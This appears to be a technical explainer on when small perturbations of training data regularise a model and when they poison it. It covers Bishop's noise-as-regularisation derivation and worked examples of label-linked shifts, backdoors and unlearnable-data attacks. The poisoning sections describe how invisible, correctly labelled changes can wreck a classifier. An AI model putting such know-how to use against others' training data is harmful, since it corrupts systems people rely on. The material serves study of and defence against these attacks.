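# Small perturbations of training inputs: when they regularise a model and when they poison it

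## Training inputs, perturbations and the decision boundary

Training inputs are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, and a perturbation is a small change to one of them, such as faint grain spread over a photograph. Engineers add random grain because it can improve a model's performance on data outside its training set. But changes no larger than this can also shift the model's boundary between two categories, and an attacker who designs them can spoil what the model learns while the pictures look the same to a person. The size of a change therefore does not determine whether it helps or harms. Most research on either effect concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and a smaller part concerns language models.

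### A classifier and its boundary

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Training requires labelled examples, each an input x with its correct class y, and a loss, a number that grows as the scores fit the label worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy. To compute it, the model converts its scores to probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The training program calculates which way to change each adjustable number in the model to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

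The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) writes it as the inputs where two classes have equal scores, f₁(x) − f₂(x) = 0, and defines the margin of an input as the length of the smallest change that moves it across the boundary.

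Forty dots on a sheet of paper can represent a training set in which each example has two numbers, its horizontal and vertical position. Nineteen blue dots lie on the left, and the twentieth sits deep among the twenty red dots on the right. A vertical line separates the colours with one mistake. A more flexible model can remove that mistake by drawing a blue region around the stray dot, which lowers its training loss, but it will then misclassify any new red dot that lands in that region. This is overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training set and makes more errors on new data.

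Suppose someone repeatedly collects forty new dots from the same source and refits both models. The straight line hardly moves, while the island appears somewhere else each time. Variance measures this movement from one training set to the next. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the refits, and it is large for the straight line if the true border between the colours is curved. For a model that estimates a quantity, Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting*, derive that expected squared error equals variance plus the square of the bias. Overfitting goes with low bias and high variance, and underfitting with high bias and low variance. Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training set, usually to lower variance while accepting some extra bias.

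In the same picture, a small change to the dots can regularise a model or poison it. If every dot jitters at random around its place, with a new position in each epoch, the stray blue dot spreads into a cloud that overlaps the clouds of its red neighbours. Drawing an island around it then reduces the training error less, so the jitter works like a penalty on sharp features of the boundary. Now suppose the dots stay in place on the page, but each also has a height, initially zero. If someone raises every blue dot slightly and lowers every red dot by the same amount, a level surface at height zero separates all forty dots, including the stray one. New dots arrive at height zero, where height carries no information about colour, so a model that relies on height does no better than chance. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but not in the inputs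 the model later receives.

### The size of a perturbation

Most of the experiments use photographs instead of dots. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue. A photograph is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or one dot in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length. Adding it to a photograph x gives the altered input x′ = x + δ, and the label y does not change.

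The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed. A common budget is 8/255 for every number, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest entry of δ in absolute value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, this lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses this limit because earlier research treated changes within it as invisible to people. Away from the ends of the brightness scale, each number has 17 permitted whole-number values, so a photograph made of 3,072 such numbers has 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a figure with 3,780 digits. If all 3,072 numbers change by the full amount, the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one is about 1.74 on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1.

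Independent noise is drawn without regard to the label, for instance by sampling each entry of δ uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255. Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so its size is given as a standard deviation, which is not directly comparable to a fixed budget. To compute an error-minimising perturbation, the designer holds a model fixed, works out which way each of the 3,072 numbers must move to lower the loss on the correct label, takes a small step, trims whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats. Steps in the opposite direction give an error-maximising perturbation.

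### Four properties that decide the effect

The evidence suggests that four things determine whether a perturbation regularises or poisons a model: whether the perturbation depends on the label, whether it is redrawn during training, its size relative to the features that separate the classes, and the fraction of the training data that contains it.

Perturbations are label-linked if a good guesser can identify the classes of unseen perturbations better than chance, without the photographs. Even randomly drawn perturbations can be label-linked. Huang and colleagues distinguish sample-wise noise, with a separate δ for each example, from class-wise noise, with one δ shared by all examples of a class. If a program draws ten random patterns and adds one to every cat, another to every dog and so on, each pattern is pure noise and yet identifies its class without error. Sample-wise perturbations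 can also be label-linked if their designer computed each one from its example's label.

Fresh noise changes each time training uses an example, so over 100 epochs a model trains on 100 versions of one photograph. Fixed noise is added to the stored dataset once, so the model trains on the same version 100 times and can memorise the noise together with the picture. Whether a perturbation is fresh is separate from whether it depends on the label. For example, adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on worst-case perturbations, uses the label to compute fresh perturbations against the current model at each step.

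Whether 8/255 is a small change depends on the data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched CIFAR-10 for the two most similar training images with different labels. The largest difference between corresponding pixel values in that pair was 0.212, nearly seven times 8/255. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the gap was 0.094 after they excluded three faulty examples, or about three times 8/255. These figures give a sense of scale, but *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) warns that they are of limited use for choosing how much noise to train with. One reason to expect this is that the distance between whole images includes differences that are irrelevant to the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 100 dimensions in which one direction carries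 the label and the rest hold noise. Two points of opposite classes can lie far apart mainly because of the noise, but the distance that matters for the boundary is the gap along the feature the classifier uses.

The share of the training data that is altered matters because the model still learns the real features from unaltered examples. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports that attacks that target chosen inputs or plant a trigger typically alter less than a tenth of the training set, while researchers studying attacks that aim to ruin a model with invisible changes have usually assumed that every example is altered.

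### Three meanings of better generalisation

A model generalises if it performs well on inputs from outside its training set, which researchers measure in three ways. Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for an unaltered test input x. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, recommend also measuring corrupted accuracy, which is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions c such as the grain of low-light photographs, motion blur or JPEG blockiness. The third measure, resistance to worst-case changes, is stricter because it counts an input as correct only if f(x′) = y for every x′ within the budget around x.

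The difference between an average and a worst case is large in practice. A classifier might label a photograph correctly under ten thousand random draws of noise and still mislabel one of the 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions. That error would not change the corrupted accuracy, but the photograph would count as a failure under the worst-case measure.

Training that improves a model on one measure can make it worse on another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues argue that it comes from current training methods, because the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and resistant to perturbations. Either way, a claim that noise "helps generalisation"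 is incomplete without the measure used.

All three measures also assume that the test inputs do not carry the training perturbation. If someone adds class-wise noise to a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, a model can use the noise as a shortcut on both, and the test will not reveal the problem.

### Who alters training data, and what they control

The people who train a model have the most control over how its training inputs are perturbed. They have the inputs and labels, and they can draw fresh noise at every step, check its effect on held-out data, and turn it off.

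Data collection can accidentally add a perturbation that is linked to the labels. Suppose one camera took most of the cat photographs and another took most of the dog photographs, and each sensor leaves its own faint, fixed pattern. Each pattern is then associated with one label, and such patterns may run through the entire dataset.

A data owner may perturb photographs before publishing them so that strangers who download them cannot train a useful model on them. In the setting of Huang and colleagues, the owner can alter only their own portion of the data, cannot interfere with training, and cannot change the perturbed images after release. Yu and Sakuma add that the owner does not know which kind of model the stranger will train, so the owner has to compute the perturbations on a substitute model and rely on them working on other models. Huang and colleagues call the owner the defender,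 while Yu and Sakuma call the same person the attacker.

An attacker in the ordinary sense wants to damage or steer someone else's model. According to NIST, an attacker may control training data, test inputs, model parameters or source code, and may be able to query the finished model. For small perturbations, control over training inputs matters most. An attack is clean-label if every altered example keeps its correct label. This restriction is often realistic. For example, people can submit files to a malware database, but anti-virus software labels them. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them.

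Poisoning is any deliberate alteration of training data that harms the resulting model. One kind, the availability attack, aims to lower accuracy on all or most test inputs. Researchers call a dataset altered this way unlearnable.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's predictions for one or a few chosen inputs while keeping its other predictions correct. The attacker must know the chosen inputs in advance but does not have to modify them later.

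A backdoor makes a model misclassify any input that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker therefore alters the training data first and later adds the trigger to a test input.

Authors use different names for these attacks. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, call attacks on overall accuracy "indiscriminate", while Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, use the term "generalisation attacks". Yu and Sakuma reserve "indiscriminate" for attacks that add new examples or change existing ones without limit. Their distinction is useful because we can learn little about perturbations of 8/255 from attacks that need false labels or visible damage.

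### What each kind of evidence can show

Yang and colleagues prove that if inputs of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right and that no change smaller than r can mislead. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so its classification does not change. The proof does not provide a way to train such a classifier from a limited sample. It also assumes that the gap holds for every image that could occur, whereas Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured it only for the images in a dataset. Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's predictions over random noise and, for some test inputs, certifies that no change below a stated size can alter the result. NIST points out that the algorithms in wide use have no general security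 proof comparable to those of modern cryptography, so the evidence for most defences is experimental.

In a controlled experiment, researchers hold the photographs, labels, network and budget constant and vary one property of the perturbation, so that they know what caused any difference in the outcome. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used this approach to investigate what determines the position of decision boundaries. They exchanged the broad shapes and the fine detail in every training image and trained new networks. The small margins should move with the exchange if the data determine where they occur, and stay in place if the network's design does. Experimental results may not hold beyond the conditions tested. A defence that withstands every attack in a study may fail against one designed to defeat it, and a result on small photographs may not apply to text.

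Field observations can show that something happens outside the laboratory, but they seldom show how often or by what mechanism. Cinà and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who uploaded pictures of portable ovens under a false antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search. In both cases, outsiders changed what a system learned or returned. They used openly offensive text and false labels, so neither case shows whether anyone has used small, correctly labelled perturbations.

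## The theory of random input noise as regularisation

When the random noise is small, we can use calculus to work out how much it adds to the loss on average. Most of the addition is a penalty on how steeply the model's output changes with its input. Adding such a penalty to the training loss is called Tikhonov regularisation. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gave the derivation that later papers build on.

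### Bishop's derivation

Suppose a model has one numerical output f(x) and a target t, the number it should produce. Its loss on an example is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − t)². Each time training uses the example, the program adds a new perturbation δ to x. The entries δᵢ have mean zero and variance η², and are uncorrelated with each other and independent of the target.

If δ is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the output at the shifted input:

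f(x + δ) ≈ f + Σᵢ δᵢ fᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ δⱼ fᵢⱼ

On the right, f is the output at the unshifted input, fᵢ is its slope along input number i, and fᵢⱼ measures how that slope changes along input number j. Put this into the loss and drop all products of three or more noise entries. What remains is

½(f − t)² + (f − t) Σᵢ δᵢ fᵢ + ½(Σᵢ δᵢ fᵢ)² + ½(f − t) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢ δⱼ fᵢⱼ

Now average over the noise. The part with a single δᵢ disappears, because each entry averages zero. Elsewhere the product δᵢδⱼ averages η² when i and j are the same and zero when they differ. The average loss is therefore

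½(f − t)² + ½η² Σᵢ fᵢ² + ½η² (f − t) Σᵢ fᵢᵢ

Noise thus adds a slope term, which is never negative, and a second-derivative term, which can have either sign. Bishop prints the second-derivative term with an extra factor of ½, which looks like a misprint because his cross-entropy formula lacks it. He credits Webb with deriving the two-term formula earlier, and notes that Matsuoka's similar 1992 analysis handled the second-order terms inconsistently. The formula is awkward as a training objective because a model can in principle drive the second-derivative term far below zero by making its output curve sharply upwards where it lies below the target.

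Bishop's own contribution was an argument for removing the second-derivative term. Suppose many examples share the same x but have different targets, whose average is ⟨t|x⟩. Without noise, the squared error is lowest when f(x) = ⟨t|x⟩. The terms that noise adds carry a factor η², so they move the best output by an amount proportional to η². The difference f − t, averaged over the targets at x, is then also proportional to η², even if individual targets lie far from f(x). The second-derivative term multiplies this difference by another η², so it is proportional to η⁴. To order η², only the Tikhonov penalty ½η² Σᵢ fᵢ² is left.

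Bishop concludes from this that the same function minimises the noisy loss and the slope-penalised loss. That is too strong when the true relation is curved, because a term can be zero at some point and still shift the minimum away from it. Suppose the target is x² and the inputs are spread evenly along the whole line. A model that receives z = x + δ does best by predicting the average of (z − δ)², which is z² + η². Minimising the squared error with the slope penalty instead gives x² + 2η². The penalty therefore raises the curve twice as far as the noise does, and the discarded term accounts for the difference. The equivalence gives the right kind of effect and the right order of magnitude, but not always the exact size.

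For the cross-entropy loss, where the output f is a probability between 0 and 1, the same steps lead Bishop to the penalty

½η² Σᵢ fᵢ² / (f(1 − f))

The penalty is easier to interpret in terms of the score a, which the model converts into the probability f. With the usual logistic conversion, fᵢ = f(1 − f)aᵢ, so the penalty equals ½η² f(1 − f) Σᵢ aᵢ². The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 where the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 where it gives one class 99% probability. Noise therefore flattens the score mainly near the decision boundary.

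### A model with one feature

For a straight-line model f(x) = wx, second derivatives are zero and the result is exact for noise of any size. Writing E[·] for an average over the data, the loss becomes ½E[(wx − t)²] + ½η²w². This is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weight to the squared error. The minimum is at

w = E[xt] / (E[x²] + η²)

Let E[x²] = 1 and let the true slope be 2, so that E[xt] = 2. The fitted slope is 2 without noise and 2/1.25 = 1.6 with η² = 0.25, so the noise multiplies the slope by 0.8.

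With unlimited data this shrinkage is simply an error, but with a small sample it may help, because the estimated slope also varies from sample to sample and shrinking reduces that variation. If the unshrunk estimate has variance v, its expected squared error is also v, because it is right on average. The shrunk estimate has variance 0.64v and is off by 0.4 on average, so its expected squared error is 0.64v + 0.16. This treats the factor 0.8 as fixed, although it varies a little in a small sample. Shrinking therefore helps only if v exceeds 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. If the targets scatter around the true line with variance 9, v is about 9/n for n examples, and noise of this strength helps with about 20 examples or fewer. It lowers the expected squared error from 0.90 to 0.74 with 10 examples, but raises it from 0.09 to 0.22 with 100.

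Weaker noise can still help in the larger sample. Noise lowers the error here when v > 4η²/(2 + η²), which holds for 100 examples if η² is below about 0.046. Even the best choice, η² = 0.0225, lowers the error only from 0.090 to 0.088. Some level of noise always helps in this model, but the benefit shrinks as the number of examples grows.

In larger models the trade-off between bias and variance can be more favourable. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) studies models in which a fixed calculation turns each input into a list of features and training adjusts only the weights on those features. Its general formula reduces to the ridge slope above when there is one feature and the noise is additive. In experiments on artificial Gaussian data where the features could not represent the true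 relation, altering the inputs could reduce variance substantially without a steady rise in bias.

### When the assumptions fail

Bishop's result requires small noise that has zero mean and is independent of the label. It also requires averaging over many draws of the noise, plentiful data, and a model flexible enough to fit the average target for each input.

How small the noise must be depends on the model. Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* that for an unspecified loss, the higher-order terms may matter as much as the lower ones, or the series may not converge. Many networks also use units whose response is two straight pieces joined at a kink, and the expansion needs corrections when noise carries an input across the kink. Larger noise also flattens slopes that the model needs, which reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

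Noise with a nonzero mean leaves a first-order term in the loss. Impulse noise, which overwrites random pixels with extreme values, is an example, because a bright pixel can hardly get brighter and so gets darker on average. For this case, *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) derives a term proportional to the noise level and the slope of the loss, in addition to the usual second-order term. If the noise has zero mean but is correlated between neighbouring pixels, the penalty also contains products of slopes at different pixels.

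If the perturbation depends on the label, the shrinkage can reverse. In the one-feature example, replacing each x with x + 0.1t adds a perturbation with a mean square of 0.13, about half that of the noise used before. The formula of Morisset and colleagues allows for such dependence and gives a slope of (2 + 1.3)/(1 + 0.4 + 0.13), or about 2.16, which is steeper than the true slope. The result is worse if the perturbation goes into a second feature that is otherwise always zero. That feature, equal to 0.1t, predicts the target exactly, so training gives it a weight of 10 and gives x a weight of zero. The model then always predicts zero on unaltered inputs, and its mean squared error is 13 instead of the achievable 9. Independent noise of the same size in the second feature would receive no weight, given enough data.

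The second-derivative term may remain unless data is plentiful and the model is flexible. A photograph usually occurs once in a training set, with one label, so there are no repeated targets at the same x to average. A model that is too rigid stays above the average target in some regions and below it in others. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* that if predictions are too high or too low on average, the term may encourage sharp bends and lead training to a poor solution.

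Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, drop the second-derivative term for a different reason from Bishop's: they assume that the model fits every training target, so f − t is zero for each example. Large networks can often do this, but the assumption is hard to reconcile with the purpose of adding noise, which is to discourage an exact fit. There is also evidence from a related problem that such terms matter. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) shows that adding noise to a network's weights, rather than its inputs, penalises a second-derivative part of the loss that the conventional analysis leaves out.

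Even a perfect slope penalty acts only at the training points. Rifai and colleagues give the example of a spike, whose slope is zero at the tip and enormous just beside it. Their fourth-order expansion shows that plain input noise penalises squared second derivatives, but only with a weight of order η⁴. They propose computing the main loss on clean inputs and adding a slope penalty of strength λ, computed at a noisy input. Squared second derivatives then receive a weight of order λη². At η = 0.1, the noise level that gave their best results, η⁴ is 0.0001, whereas λη² is 0.001 if λ is 0.1, and λ can be set separately. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their best network with both noise and a slope penalty misclassified 1.19% of test images, against 1.33% with noise alone. Their expansion also leaves a product of first and third derivatives that can have either sign, so Bishop's difficulty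 remains, but at a higher order.

### Fresh noise, fixed noise and the number of copies

All these formulas average over the noise, but a training run draws noise for each example only once per epoch if the noise is resampled each epoch, or once in total if it is fixed.

For the one-feature model with thousands of examples, a single fixed draw of noise for each example gives nearly the same averages as fresh noise, so the slope still comes out near 1.6. The difference matters when a model has enough adjustable weights to fit the noise in each example. A linear model with 3,072 weights can fit the targets of 1,000 noisy photographs exactly, and when it does, the noise no longer acts as a penalty. If the training set contains four noisy copies of each photograph, the 3,072 weights must meet 4,000 conditions, and an exact fit is generally impossible.

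Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, worked out this transition for a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. Before training, they make ℓ copies of each of the n inputs and add independent noise to each copy. Training then adjusts the k weights in the second layer. Without noise, the error on new data peaks when k is about n, where the model can just fit every example. With ℓ noisy copies, the peak moves to k = ℓn, and the noise lowers the error for models below that size. As ℓ grows, the effect approaches that of a ridge penalty that weights some directions more than others, together with a change in how the network's units respond. In their simulations, 70 to 180 copies came close to this limit.

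These results assume Gaussian inputs, and the proof depends on a conjecture that certain nonlinear features behave like Gaussian ones with matching statistics. The simulations agree closely with the predictions, but photographs are not Gaussian. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) treats an even simpler problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian, and gives an explicit formula for how the noise variance and the number of noisy copies affect a bound on the expected gap between training and test error. The actual gap may be smaller than this bound.

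Levi and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the distinction between fresh and fixed noise. They found no difference between drawing noise once before training and redrawing it every epoch, except when the program processed about ten examples or fewer at a time. But they fed the network one extra random number per example, through separate weights, instead of perturbing the pixels. This probably gives the network much less to memorise than 3,072 altered pixel values would.

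The analysis explains why the number of examples per training step matters. The first-order term averages to zero over many draws of the noise, but a single step leaves a remainder proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples. Going from 16 examples to 1,600 makes this remainder ten times smaller. The second-order term, which acts as the penalty, does not shrink in this way, so with large batches it outweighs the remainder.

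### Noise in hidden layers

A neural network computes its output in successive layers, each a list of numbers calculated from the layer before, and those between input and output are called hidden. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise in the input and every hidden layer. For squared error, the main part of what the noise adds to the loss is

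½ Σₖ σₖ² ‖Jₖ‖²

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise in layer k and ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to every number in that layer. Layer 0 is the input, so noise in the input alone gives Bishop's slope term.

Adding noise to every layer penalises the layers near the output most. How strongly layer 3 responds to layer 2 affects the slope of the output with respect to the input, layer 1 and layer 2, so it enters three terms of the sum, whereas the response of layer 1 to the input enters only one. Camuto and colleagues also describe the penalty in terms of frequency. The wave sin(ωx) has an average squared slope of ω²/2, so doubling its frequency quadruples the penalty. Training therefore favours functions that vary slowly.

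Camuto and colleagues numerically estimated the remainder that includes Bishop's second-derivative term. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, the slope penalty was larger than the remainder before training for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 steps. This complements Bishop's argument, which applies at the end of training, when the model has reached its minimum. Camuto and colleagues also trained networks on the house-number photographs of SVHN with the slope penalty instead of noise, and the test loss followed almost the same course as with noise.

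*Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from an overlapping group, qualifies this. It examines the randomness that remains in training but is left out of the averaged penalty. Each training step uses particular draws of noise, so its direction deviates from the average one. Although the injected noise is Gaussian, these deviations are lopsided and occasionally very large. In the paper's mathematical model of training, they pull the network away from the low points of the loss. In the experiments, networks trained with noise also did worse than networks trained on the averaged penalty alone. On this account, the benefit of noise comes from its average effect, and the randomness itself is harmful. Bishop had treated noise and the penalty as interchangeable when the noise is small.

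### Noise that follows the data

Bishop's penalty weights slopes in every direction equally because the noise is isotropic, or equally strong in all directions. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural photographs lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. If photographs of 3,072 numbers lay near a surface of 30 dimensions, on average only 30/3,072 of an isotropic perturbation's squared length, about 1%, would lie along the surface. The rest would point away from it, toward images that are not plausible photographs.

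Jacobsen and colleagues compared isotropic noise with three kinds that stay on or close to the surface. Tangent noise keeps only the part of a Gaussian perturbation that is parallel to the surface at the training point. This straight step slightly leaves the surface where it is curved, so geodesic noise instead follows the shortest path along the surface, and Brownian noise takes many small random steps along it. They repeated the expansion for tangent noise and found that it penalises the slope along the surface but not the slope perpendicular to it.

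They tested the four kinds of noise on surfaces in three dimensions, mostly with 200 training points. The clearest result came from the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet whose neighbouring turns are close in space but far apart along the sheet. A perturbation that leaves the sheet can land near the next turn, where the correct output is different. Isotropic noise left the mean squared error the same as without noise. Tangent noise reduced it to 0.62 of that value, geodesic noise to 0.47 and Brownian noise to 0.46. On the other five surfaces, the differences were small compared with the variation between the five runs, and on one of them, a thin ring, every kind of noise gave a higher average error than training without noise.

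These surfaces had known formulas and only one direction pointing away from them. The authors expect a larger advantage in high-dimensional data, where most of an isotropic perturbation points away from the surface, but they did not test this. Nobody has a formula for the surface that photographs lie on, so a program would have to estimate it from examples.

Whether penalising slopes that point off the surface is wasteful depends on the measure of generalisation. These slopes do not affect clean accuracy if test photographs stay on the surface. But Levi and colleagues note that worst-case attacks usually exploit directions off the surface, because the training data constrain the model least there. To first order, the slope in such a direction determines how far a perturbation of a given size can move the output, and tangent noise does not reduce that slope.

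## The theory of perturbations that move the decision boundary

Bishop could drop the first-order term from his expansion because he assumed that the noise averages zero for every example. Without that assumption, a small perturbation can pull the decision boundary in a particular direction. For a loss L and a small perturbation δ, the average loss is approximately

L(x, y) + E[δ | x, y] · ∇L + terms in δ²

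Here E[δ | x, y] is the average perturbation for examples with input x and label y, and ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss along each input number. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the average perturbation differs between classes, the first-order term is generally nonzero.

A linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, shows what the term does in training. The model computes a score w·x and predicts +1 if the score is positive. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss is ∇L = −y(1 − p)w, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. Suppose the perturbation adds c on average to inputs of class +1 and subtracts c from inputs of class −1, so that E[δ | x, y] = yc. Because y² = 1, the first-order term is

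−(1 − p) w·c

Training can therefore lower the loss by increasing w·c, which puts more weight on the direction of the perturbation. Bishop's slope penalty tends to shrink weights instead. If every perturbation becomes ten times smaller, the slope penalty falls a hundredfold but the first-order term falls only tenfold.

The first-order term can be zero even when a perturbation is related to the label. If someone adds zero-mean grain to the cat photographs and none to the dog photographs, the average perturbation is zero for both classes, but a flexible model can learn to classify grainy photographs as cats.

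### Independent noise in a classifier with two features

In a simple example, two equally common classes have inputs with two features. The class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Within each class, the features are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Each class mean therefore lies one standard deviation from zero on both features, so the two features are equally informative, although the second is ten times smaller.

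A linear discriminant weights each feature by its mean in class +1 divided by its variance within a class, which gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10. In class +1, the score x₁ + 10x₂ has mean 1 + 1 = 2 and variance 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. The classifier errs when the score falls below zero, which is 2/√2 = 1.41 standard deviations below the mean. It therefore misclassifies 7.9% of inputs, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on these classes.

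Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both features during training raises their variances to 1.09 and 0.10, and the weights become 0.92 and 1. The noise hardly changes the first weight but divides the second by ten, which turns the boundary by 37 degrees. Error on clean inputs rises to 13.5%. On test inputs with the same noise, however, the new classifier errs on 15.7%, against 27.4% for the one trained on clean data.

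These figures assume unlimited data, so they omit the benefit that noise can have when there are few examples. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) likewise separates the problem of predicting for error-free inputs from that of predicting for inputs as noisy as the training data. The best boundary for one problem is generally not the best for the other.

### Measurement error in statistics

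Statisticians call this shrinking of weights attenuation or regression dilution. It arises, for example, when a medical study relates a health outcome to a single imprecise measurement of each patient. If X is the true value, with variance σ_X², and the measurement adds independent error of variance σ_ε², then *Reflection on modern methods* gives the fitted slope as

β_W = β_X · σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_ε²)

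This formula also gives the result in the earlier ridge example, where noise of variance 0.25 reduced a slope from 2 to 1.6. For the two weights above, noise multiplies the first by 1/1.09 and the second by 0.01/0.10. The boundary turns because the second feature's variance is small next to the noise, so its weight shrinks much more than the first. If both weights shrank by the same factor, the classifier would become less confident but make the same predictions.

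The formula requires what epidemiologists call non-differential error. *Regression dilution bias* defines this as error for which the measured value gives no information about the outcome beyond what the true value gives. It corresponds to noise that is independent of the label. For logistic regression, which is closer to a classifier, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* says that the factor holds only approximately, and only when the error is small or the effect is modest.

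With several variables, independent error can also make an estimated effect larger. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this in *Random measurement error* with studies of cardiovascular risk. Suppose the target equals x₁ exactly, and x₂ has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both variables have variance 1. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to x₁ alone changes the fitted weights from 1 and 0 to 0.59 and 0.33, because the model uses x₂ as a partial substitute for the noisy x₁. Noise on one feature can therefore increase a classifier's reliance on another.

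Some measurement errors do not attenuate the slope. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* contrasts classical error, where measurements scatter around the true value, with Berkson error, where true values scatter around the recorded one. Berkson error occurs, for example, when researchers record an island's average radiation dose for everyone living there. In a linear model, Berkson error leaves the slope unbiased. Noise that a training program adds to photographs scatters around the original pixels, so it corresponds to classical error.

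### Shifts that depend on the label

In the two-feature example, suppose an attacker shifts the second feature by 0.2 in each class, so that its mean changes from 0.1 to −0.1 in class +1 and from −0.1 to 0.1 in class −1. The two classes are as far apart as before, so training error stays at 7.9%, but the fitted weights are now 1 and −10. On clean inputs of class +1, the first feature adds 1 to the mean score and the second subtracts 1, so the mean score is 0 and the classifier is wrong half the time.

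The boundary turns by only 11 degrees, compared with 37 degrees under independent noise, but the damage is greater. The angle on a graph is a poor measure of harm when one feature varies ten times as much as the other.

The table gives the result for several changes to the training data, always with unlimited examples and clean test inputs.

| Change to the training data | Weights of the two features | Clean error |
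|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 10 | 7.9% |
| Independent noise of standard deviation 0.3 on both features | 0.92 and 1 | 13.5% |
| Second feature moved by 0.2 up or down at random | 1 and 2 | 12.0% |
| Second feature moved by 0.2 toward its own class | 1 and 30 | 10.3% |
| Moved by 0.2 against its own class, in 20% of examples | 1 and 3.7 | 10.0% |
| The same in 50% of examples | 1 and 0 | 15.9% |
| The same in 80% of examples | 1 and −3.7 | 27.6% |
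| The same in all examples | 1 and −10 | 50% |

A random shift of 0.2 in the second feature lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, while a shift of the same size against the label lowers it by 42. The share of altered examples matters because the discriminant depends on the feature's average. If a fraction q of the examples shifts by b against the label, the mean in class +1 is 0.1 − qb. With b = 0.2, the mean changes sign once more than half the examples have shifted, and before that the attacker can only make the feature less useful. A larger shift would lower this threshold, to a tenth of the data with b = 1.

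A shift unrelated to the label can also do harm if its mean is not zero. Raising the second feature by 0.2 in every example of both classes moves the boundary by the same distance. On unshifted test inputs, the classifier misclassifies half of class +1 and 0.2% of class −1, or about 25% overall.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses a closely related model with one strong feature of mean 1 and d weak features of mean η, all multiplied by the label and all with the same variance. An attacker shifts each weak feature by 2η, either against the label or toward it. The paper proves that both shifts raise the error on clean data and that the shift against the label always raises it more. The errors in the table follow the same order, with 7.9% for no shift, 10.3% for the shift toward the label and 50% for the shift against it.

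Their model also shows how invisible changes can add up. With variance 1, η = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the weak features together are exactly as informative as the second feature in the table. An attacker who moves each of them by 0.02, a fiftieth of its standard deviation, raises the clean error from 7.9% to 50%. With 40,000 weak features, the same shift raises the error from 1.3% to 91%, because the reversed features outweigh the strong one. If the attacker chose the direction of every shift at random, the weights would barely change.

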